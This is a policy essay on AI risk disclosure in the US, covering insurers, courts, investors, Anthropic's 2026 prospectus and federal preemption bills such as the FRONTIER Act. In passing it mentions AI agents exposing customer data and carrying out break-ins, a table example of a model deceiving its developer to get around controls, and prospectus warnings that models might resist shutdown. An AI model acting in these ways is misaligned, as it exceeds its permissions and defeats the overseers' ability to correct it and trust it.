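Insurers have few past AI claims from which to estimate future ones. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their wording as AI agents took on more autonomous work. Insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that somebody broke in. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exposes customers' data, there may be no hacker and no unauthorized access, so the insurer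 and the company could disagree about whether the policy covers the loss.

Some insurers run simulations to estimate how often a model makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times likens to an audit. PYMNTS expects premiums to depend increasingly on what an AI agent is allowed to do, when a human must approve its actions, and whether the company monitors it and keeps records. SB 53 was written for a different purpose. A safety framework published under it may explain what a developer will do if its model can help make a weapon, but an insurer covering a bank's AI agent needs to know how often that agent sends money to the wrong account.

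Even specialist AI insurance policies may exclude the behavior that worries people most. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover a named model only for its declared purpose, while others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic has conceded that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so a customer might struggle to explain any frontier model well enough to qualify for coverage under the second kind of policy.

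Exclusions could still be an early stage of a market. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares them with the history of cyber insurance. General policies first covered hacking without mentioning it, then insurers excluded it and later sold separate policies for it. Reuters cites Munich Re's estimate that the cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025. If AI insurance develops in the same way, public incident data would help insurers set prices sooner.

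### Safety documents as evidence in court

A liability insurer mostly pays what courts award, so its prices depend partly on how judges and juries treat a developer's safety documents. Ball warned that a published framework could show that a developer knew about a danger. It could also suggest that a precaution was practical if the developer had promised it and then skipped it. Rivals' frameworks could show what other companies considered reasonable. A developer that had followed a sensible plan could use the same documents in its defense.

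American courts often let juries consider a company's own rules without treating them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a wet floor, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's safety manual was evidence of what Walmart regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does and that the law should not discourage this.

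SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their frameworks, which makes it harder to say how much a breach should count in a negligence case. Courts often treat a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as proof of it. A victim could therefore argue that breaching a framework is stronger evidence than breaching a store's internal manual. The developer could answer that it wrote the rule itself and that legislators left enforcement to the Attorney General.

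The fear of creating evidence can make a company less safe. Say a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and victims would have a 40 percent chance of winning in court. The company's expected cost is $4 million. A frank internal report would help engineers reduce the chance of an accident to 1.5 percent, but it would also raise the victims' chance of winning to 80 percent. The company's expected cost would rise to $6 million, even though the report had reduced the expected harm to the public from $10 million to $7.5 million. (All of these numbers are made up.)

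Courts can change this calculation by treating a failure to investigate as careless. If victims had a 70 percent chance of winning against a company that never looked for the danger, staying ignorant would cost the company $7 million on average, more than writing the report would.

A company can also write the report but try to keep it out of court. American law protects many confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), a press release from a seller of workplace safety software, promotes a guide that advises companies to separate routine safety work from investigations of severe incidents. Lawyers would direct those investigations, and few employees would see the results. The guide is about workplace accidents, but an AI developer could do the same and publish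 only the short summary that SB 53 requires.

The press release also describes *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 decision by a federal judge in New York that particular conversations with an AI system were not privileged. The judge's reasoning suggested that the result might differ if lawyers had directed the AI use. Developers that use their own models for safety research therefore have another reason to involve lawyers early.

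Legislators could bar the use of some safety documents in lawsuits, as federal law already does for the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about plane crashes in damages cases. This would encourage developers to be frank, but it would also take evidence away from people they had harmed. A compromise would be to protect the analysis but not the underlying facts, such as test scores and the dates when managers learned of them.

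Lawyers were already using developers' publications in 2026. California did so in its complaint against OpenAI, though that was not a negligence case. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups has also sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Published warnings would not by themselves show that a developer had been careless or had harmed anyone.

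### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material information. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To decide whether a possible event is material, courts consider both its probability and its size.

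Investors judge the size of an accident by its effect on the company. A 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost a developer $50 billion matters to them because the expected loss is $1 billion. A 2 percent chance of an accident that kills many people abroad but costs the developer only $100 million has an expected cost of $2 million, which hardly affects a trillion-dollar company. Investors might still care if they expected a scandal or new regulation to follow.

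The AI Disclosures Project, a research program at the Social Science Research Council, wants to use this body of law to govern AI. In Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, its researchers propose that the SEC:

- explain which AI risks and incidents are material
- require prompt reports of material AI incidents, and an annual account of how each company manages its AI risks
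- prosecute companies that mislead investors about AI

They also want Congress to reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act that made it easier for large companies to raise money without reporting publicly.

Strauss and colleagues take as their model a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks. Listed companies must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The researchers think the rule has made reports faster and easier to compare. To show that AI needs something similar, they examined more than 7,800 company announcements about AI on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. AI may have gone well for most of these companies, so the tone doesn't prove that they hid bad news. But the researchers also cite a study finding that even large companies' warnings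 about AI were mostly boilerplate.

In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue that corporate filings should cover only the commercial risks of companies competing for profit, not fears of a runaway superintelligence. Advocates of catastrophic-risk laws, by contrast, want to know about dangers whether or not they affect profits. Strauss and O'Reilly would define reportable incidents to include major outages, widespread repairs for customers and important changes to a model's safeguards. They admit that no disclosure system will fix every AI risk.

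The two approaches would therefore bring out different events.

| Event | Incident report under SB 53? | Report to investors under the project's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| A long outage drives away major customers | No | Yes, if material |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Yes, if material, as the 2023 cyber rule already requires of listed companies |
| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer to get around controls, making a catastrophe materially more likely | Yes | Only if a reasonable investor would consider it important |

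Securities law can fill a gap in SB 53 when model weights are stolen. The weights are a trillion-dollar developer's most valuable secret, so a serious theft would almost certainly be material to its shareholders, and they would learn of it even if California never received an incident report.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The prospectus lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and so did not follow Strauss and O'Reilly's distinction.

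Anthropic's IPO filing also warns that models might resist being shut down, and that models which help build their successors might pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic told investors that it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee they will be right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that the company might discover some capabilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at great expense.

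Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who defended SB 1047, was less impressed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal business. Both descriptions can be true, since most of the 93 pages could concern competition, chips and regulation.

The Securities Act of 1933 gives companies a strong reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors can recover losses caused by a material falsehood or omission in a prospectus, even if the company made an honest mistake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so its potential liability is far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. This gives investors far better protection against false safety claims than the public has. But it would compensate investors for losses on their shares, not people injured by a model. And investors can't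 judge how likely a danger is just from a warning that it exists.

OpenAI has told the public much less. Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that the company had confidentially filed a draft prospectus by June 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a public share sale in 2026. Its list of risks will stay private until at least 15 days before it begins presenting the sale to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. The same duty to disclose has therefore produced a public document from only one of these two leading developers so far.

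### Did share prices react to the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they disclosed in July that their agents had carried out break-ins, so there was no daily share price to watch. Meta and SpaceX, which operates the Grok chatbot, were listed, but Meta's advertising business and SpaceX's rocket business also affect their value.

Private valuations are a crude substitute. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and, according to SmartAsset, at $1.25 trillion in early November, after most of the incidents had become public. The incidents did not drive investors away, since the valuation rose about 47 percent, but they may still have had some effect. OpenAI had reportedly hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but reduced its target to as much as $20 billion. Investors were also worried about the cost of data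 centers at the time, and the two effects can't be separated using valuations alone.

Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers evidently thought the company was worth the risks it had described, but nobody knows what they would have paid without the warnings.

Researchers can now study how Anthropic's shares respond to new incidents, as Hamilton did for polluters' shares in 1989. But Anthropic warned that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry. If all AI shares fell together, comparing Anthropic's with its rivals' would not reveal the drop.

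Investors also have less control over Anthropic than over most listed companies. Its seven founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders who dislike the company's approach to safety can sell, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they can't outvote the founders. Tomei and colleagues say that investors worry less about risk during a boom, so the pressure from selling may be weakest when developers are expanding fastest.

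### Losses that nobody prices

Insurers, courts and investors can price a loss only if someone can pay for it. Suppose the accident in the insurance example would do $100 billion of damage. If the developer became careful, the expected harm would fall by $1.2 billion a year, but the developer would save only $12 million, or 1 percent of that, on its $1 billion policy. Courts could make the developer pay more, but only until its assets ran out, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

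Anthropic can pay for more harm than most companies. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. However, it had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for its remaining assets. Victims could not rely on its market value of more than $1 trillion either, because the shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

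Insurers have a further problem when many customers rely on the same model. An insurer might have 1,000 policies of $10 million each, with a 1 percent yearly chance of a claim on each. If the accidents are unrelated, it pays about 10 claims, or $100 million, in a typical year. If one faulty model causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs $10 billion available at once. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review.

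Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread such losses more widely. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers could then draw on much larger financial markets. Reliable incident reports would help insurers and investors agree on whether the disaster had occurred. The bonds would still cover losses only up to the amount investors had put in.

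Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry want the federal government to cover losses above a certain level. If taxpayers covered these losses for free, developers would have even less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The government could charge each developer a premium based on its risk, but officials would then have to estimate that risk, which would require much of the information that disclosure laws are meant to provide.

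## Why is disclosure traded for limits on state AI laws?

Insurers, courts and investors could use better information about AI risk, but they don't need it in a different format from each state. Many people who want Congress to require disclosure also want it to stop states from writing their own rules for developers. In exchange for reporting to the public, the largest companies would get relief from state legislation. Ball drafted a version of this bargain in autumn 2025, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill on similar terms in July 2026, which Trahan was rewriting by December.

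### What preemption does

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject, even without setting a federal rule of its own. Lawyers call this preemption. When Congress does set a rule, it can make it a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't.

Market-oriented analysts who want preemption usually want a federal ceiling on state rules. A frontier developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state with a tenth of the country's AI customers passes a rule that costs $100 million a year, and developers spread the cost over all their customers. The state's residents pay $10 million. If the rule is worth $20 million to them and nothing to anyone else, they have good reason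 to support it, even though the country as a whole loses $80 million.

States can also regulate too little. Suppose instead that the rule prevents disasters and is worth $200 million nationally, of which the state's residents get $20 million. If the developers are based there, the state might bear $60 million of the cost in lost jobs and taxes, and reject the rule. This is also an argument for national legislation, but for a stricter law than states would write.

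Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that 1,134 state AI bills were introduced in 2025 and 131 became law, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

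The count covers AI bills of every kind. The three state laws on catastrophic risk, in California, New York and Illinois, require developers to publish nearly the same documents. Frontier developers therefore face less of a patchwork on this subject than the count suggests, although Illinois also requires audits and other states could add other requirements.

### Ball's draft statute

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked those laws with almost nothing in return. Ball's draft, published a few months later in Hyperdimensional, would require companies to make disclosures in exchange for three years without new state rules. He called this "as modest a cost to bear" as companies could hope for.

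Ball's draft would require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months to publish a safety framework. His earlier proposal with Ramakrishnan set the same threshold for a single year, so the new test would cover companies spending about a third as much a year. The framework would have to name the executive responsible for it and explain how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's test results.

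Unlike SB 53, the draft counts the theft of unreleased model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. However, it sets no deadline for reporting incidents, and each developer instead commits to its own in its framework. It also has no whistleblower protection, which Ball had considered the one indispensable measure a year earlier.

The draft would make developers publish a model specification if they have at least 25 million monthly American users or if they make language models designed mainly for children. The specification would list the rules that no customer or user can override and describe protections for minors, with test evidence.

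Ball based this requirement on an executive order he had helped write against "woke AI" in federal agencies. He expected the requirement to cover Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to need a safety framework. Developers would also have to keep every old version of the specification online and explain each substantive change. The draft doesn't require this for safety frameworks, and Zhu later found many unannounced changes to them.

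A violation of the draft would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act. The FTC could seek penalties and court orders, and write narrow rules on matters such as the format of reports. The draft sets no dollar amount for penalties. Unlike SB 53, it does not expressly require developers to follow their frameworks, though the FTC could treat a false claim of compliance as deception. It requires no audits and gives no one the power to block a model.

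**The bar on state laws.** For three years, states could not impose new duties on how developers build, train, test or release models in four areas:

- prices set by algorithms
- discrimination by algorithms
- disclosure
- mental health

States could still regulate how schools or therapists use AI, and enforce general laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights. The limits on state AI laws would end after three years, but the federal disclosure duties would remain.

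The draft's bar on state AI laws is broader than the disclosure it requires in return. The draft contains no federal rule on pricing or discrimination, and the bar would protect small developers that have nothing to disclose. The bar would also take effect immediately, while developers would have 180 days to publish their first frameworks. Ball acknowledged that preemption works best when people agree on the right rules, and that they don't yet agree on AI, but he argued that this uncertainty is also a reason for states to wait.

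### The White House and Utah's H.B. 286

The administration tried to restrain the states without a new statute. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC sought comments in July 2026 on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president can't eliminate state laws and that the FTC has no authority to preempt them.

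The White House also opposed a Republican's disclosure bill. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a former technology sales manager at Google, proposed H.B. 286, the AI Transparency Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used SB 53's computing threshold and put the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Those whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

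These duties resemble those that Ball, who had worked in the same White House, wanted Congress to impose. But on February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then failed in the Senate. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the next session. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

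Because Congress had passed no disclosure law, blocking H.B. 286 left Utah with neither a state requirement nor a federal one. Someone who thinks only Congress should require disclosure could still agree with the White House.

### The Great American AI Act and OpenAI's blueprint

Obernolte and Trahan released the first bipartisan version of the bargain, their draft of the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. Trahan has attributed her support to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows SB 53's thresholds in its definitions.

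The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The federal disclosure and audit duties would have expired with the bar, whereas Ball's would have been permanent.

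According to Hendrix, two technology trade groups supported the draft, and several civil society organizations attacked its preemption of some state laws. Leaders of a Democratic House commission on AI wrote that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called tying state legislators' hands "a generational mistake". Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, feared that fifty different state laws would let China get ahead.

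OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which appears to be a critical markup of that blueprint, objects that the blueprint's rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", a term the blueprint never defines. There are no agreed ways yet to measure dangers such as loss of control, and CAISI would develop them later with the companies it was measuring. The institute compares this to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which after four years still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. Such delays matter more in a bill with preemption, because states could lose their rules long before the federal ones work.

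### Bullock's objection

Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed for frontier AI, but concluded that the draft's preemption of state AI laws would make the law as a whole do more harm than good.

He thought the federal government could do things that states can't. xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing what he calls a bare-bones framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard for these frameworks. Federal officials could also license auditors and police their conflicts of interest, which he doubted Illinois could do well.

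But the draft would have blocked far more state laws than it replaced. Courts often judge a state law by its effect rather than its label. When California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, the Supreme Court treated the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state make. Bullock expected courts to treat AI laws the same way. The draft would then almost certainly have blocked California's law on training-data summaries and a Texas ban on building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have blocked child safety rules for chatbots, if developers could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

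He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. If AI became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, states could not respond with new rules for developers, and Congress might not respond either. He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports replace only state rules on the same subjects.

### The FRONTIER Act

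Obernolte and Trahan moved towards that position seven weeks later. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the new bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops the earlier draft's sections on education, jobs and research, and narrows the ban on state laws to three subjects.

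Ball clearly influenced the bill. It uses his test of $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and its preemption section repeats his phrases "Covered Subject Area" and "new substantive obligations". But it leaves out his three-year limit.

| | Ball's draft (2025) | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $1 billion in research spending over 36 months for frameworks; 25 million monthly users, or a model for children, for specifications | Models above 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million a year; heaviest duties above $500 million | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for developers with $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue across 36 months, and most for those with $10 billion and over $5 billion |
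| Disclosure | Safety framework and model specification | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports, normally within 72 hours |
| Audits | None required | Licensed auditors every six months | Yearly compliance audit; continuing assessment of the very largest by a licensed verifier |
| Power to block a model | None | No clear power | Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
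| State laws barred | New duties on developers in four areas | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long the bar lasts | Three years | Three years | No end date |
| How long the federal duties last | No end date | Three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It would require developers to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue over violations. The bill leaves out the earlier draft's whistleblower protections.

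### Does the preemption still exceed the federal duties?

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's preemption as matched to the functions the act takes over. It names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The match is much closer than in the June draft, though some gaps remain. The bill also expressly preserves state laws that protect minors.

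The bill's bar on state laws would take effect on enactment, since the bill sets no later date, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. If the bar immediately stopped California from enforcing SB 53, they could go months without a legal duty to publish a framework. A state could argue that the bill bars only "new" obligations and that SB 53 already exists, but the sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to displace it.

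The bar on state laws also protects developers of every size. Its clauses on disclosure and audits apply to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models, so states could argue that they may still regulate smaller models. But the clause on incident reports covers safety incidents involving any AI model, so a state might be unable to make a small developer report the theft of its model, even though federal law wouldn't require a report either. Federal officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so this gap could grow.

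Courts could create another gap by striking down the federal duty to publish risk assessments as unconstitutional compelled speech while leaving the preemption of state disclosure laws in place. States would then be unable to try a narrower law that the courts might accept. A clause ending the preemption if the federal duties were struck down would prevent this.

Even a perfect match would stop states from improving disclosure. California could not require developers to list every promise they had weakened, as Zhu proposed, or to write safety cases. Federal officials could require some of this by regulation, but if they didn't, no state could test whether it worked.

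### The states' case

States can make rules sooner than Congress and learn from each other's mistakes. Fiefia, who calls them "laboratories of democracy", was among 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a June 16 letter against the Great American AI Act's freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to get courts to strike down state laws, which fits Bullock's reading of the draft.

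Fiefia told a Washington panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith reports this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit was in the earlier draft. The FRONTIER Act's bar on state AI laws has no end date, so Fiefia's complaint applies to it even more strongly.

Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is a more moderate position than the slogan suggests. The FRONTIER Act divides authority in roughly the same way. It would probably block the safety plans and incident reports in his bill, H.B. 286, but allow its child protection plans. If Congress passed a good law on catastrophic risk, he would have less reason to object to losing the blocked provisions.

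At the same panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent laws are hardest on small companies. His example was a set of online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. This conflict is real, but it concerns consumer services, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most state rules on child safety in place.

### After the election

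In September the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

They also relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. On November 19 her office released an outline that made the federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a limit, so they could keep any law that was more protective. The full text was still not public at the end of the month.

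A federal floor meets much of Bullock's objection, because states could still respond to new dangers. But developers would lose most of the benefit they were supposed to get, because they would have to comply with federal law and any stricter state laws. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means, for example if a state required incident reports within 24 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident than federal law does.

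Trahan will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January. She will still need Republican votes, because her party is four short of the 60 senators usually needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. If she can't get those votes for a bill that lets states set stricter rules, she may have to offer limits on state laws again.

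### Who would support disclosure without preemption?

Ball's record suggests that he would support mandatory disclosure without limits on state laws in return. His 2024 disclosure plan asked for no such limits, and he thought SB 53 was worth passing while Congress did nothing. The Reason Foundation also gave SB 53 qualified support, and both consider disclosure useful even without those limits.

Other supporters of preemption seem to accept disclosure mainly as a concession to get preemption passed. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which required almost no disclosure. Thierer wanted Congress to override state rules and only left room for a federal duty to disclose. The White House opposed Utah's bill outright. If preemption had enough votes to pass alone, these supporters might have little reason to keep the disclosure requirements.

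Ball's three-year limit gives the bargain a better justification than vote-trading. He called the pause a "learning period". Developers would publish what they knew, legislators would study it, and states could then write better rules. This follows from the argument that governments should get information before they regulate. The same justification doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act's permanent ceiling, because states would still see the reports but could never use what they learned to change the disclosure rules. Congress could still change those rules, but it passes few laws.

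### Do audits and emergency orders fit the original argument?

The FRONTIER Act requires much more than Ball's 2025 draft did. Its yearly compliance audits are still consistent with the argument for disclosure, because officials learn nothing from false reports.

The continuing assessments are harder to reconcile with it, because the licensed verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk. But the bill sets no direct penalty for a developer that rejects the verifier's advice. The developer must reply within 14 days, the verifier gives an opinion on the reply, and the Commerce Department sees both. Unless Commerce writes stricter rules, the process is closer to a required second opinion than to a license.

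The power to block a model goes beyond disclosure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A longer order would require a formal finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

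A market-oriented analyst might still prefer the FRONTIER Act's process to the government's existing powers. When the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no hearing beforehand. Under the Act, a developer could demand a hearing at which the department had to justify its order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as trade policy. Courts also could not review the initial order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Developers depend heavily on the first few months of sales, so 45 days off the market could be very expensive even if the government turned out to be wrong.
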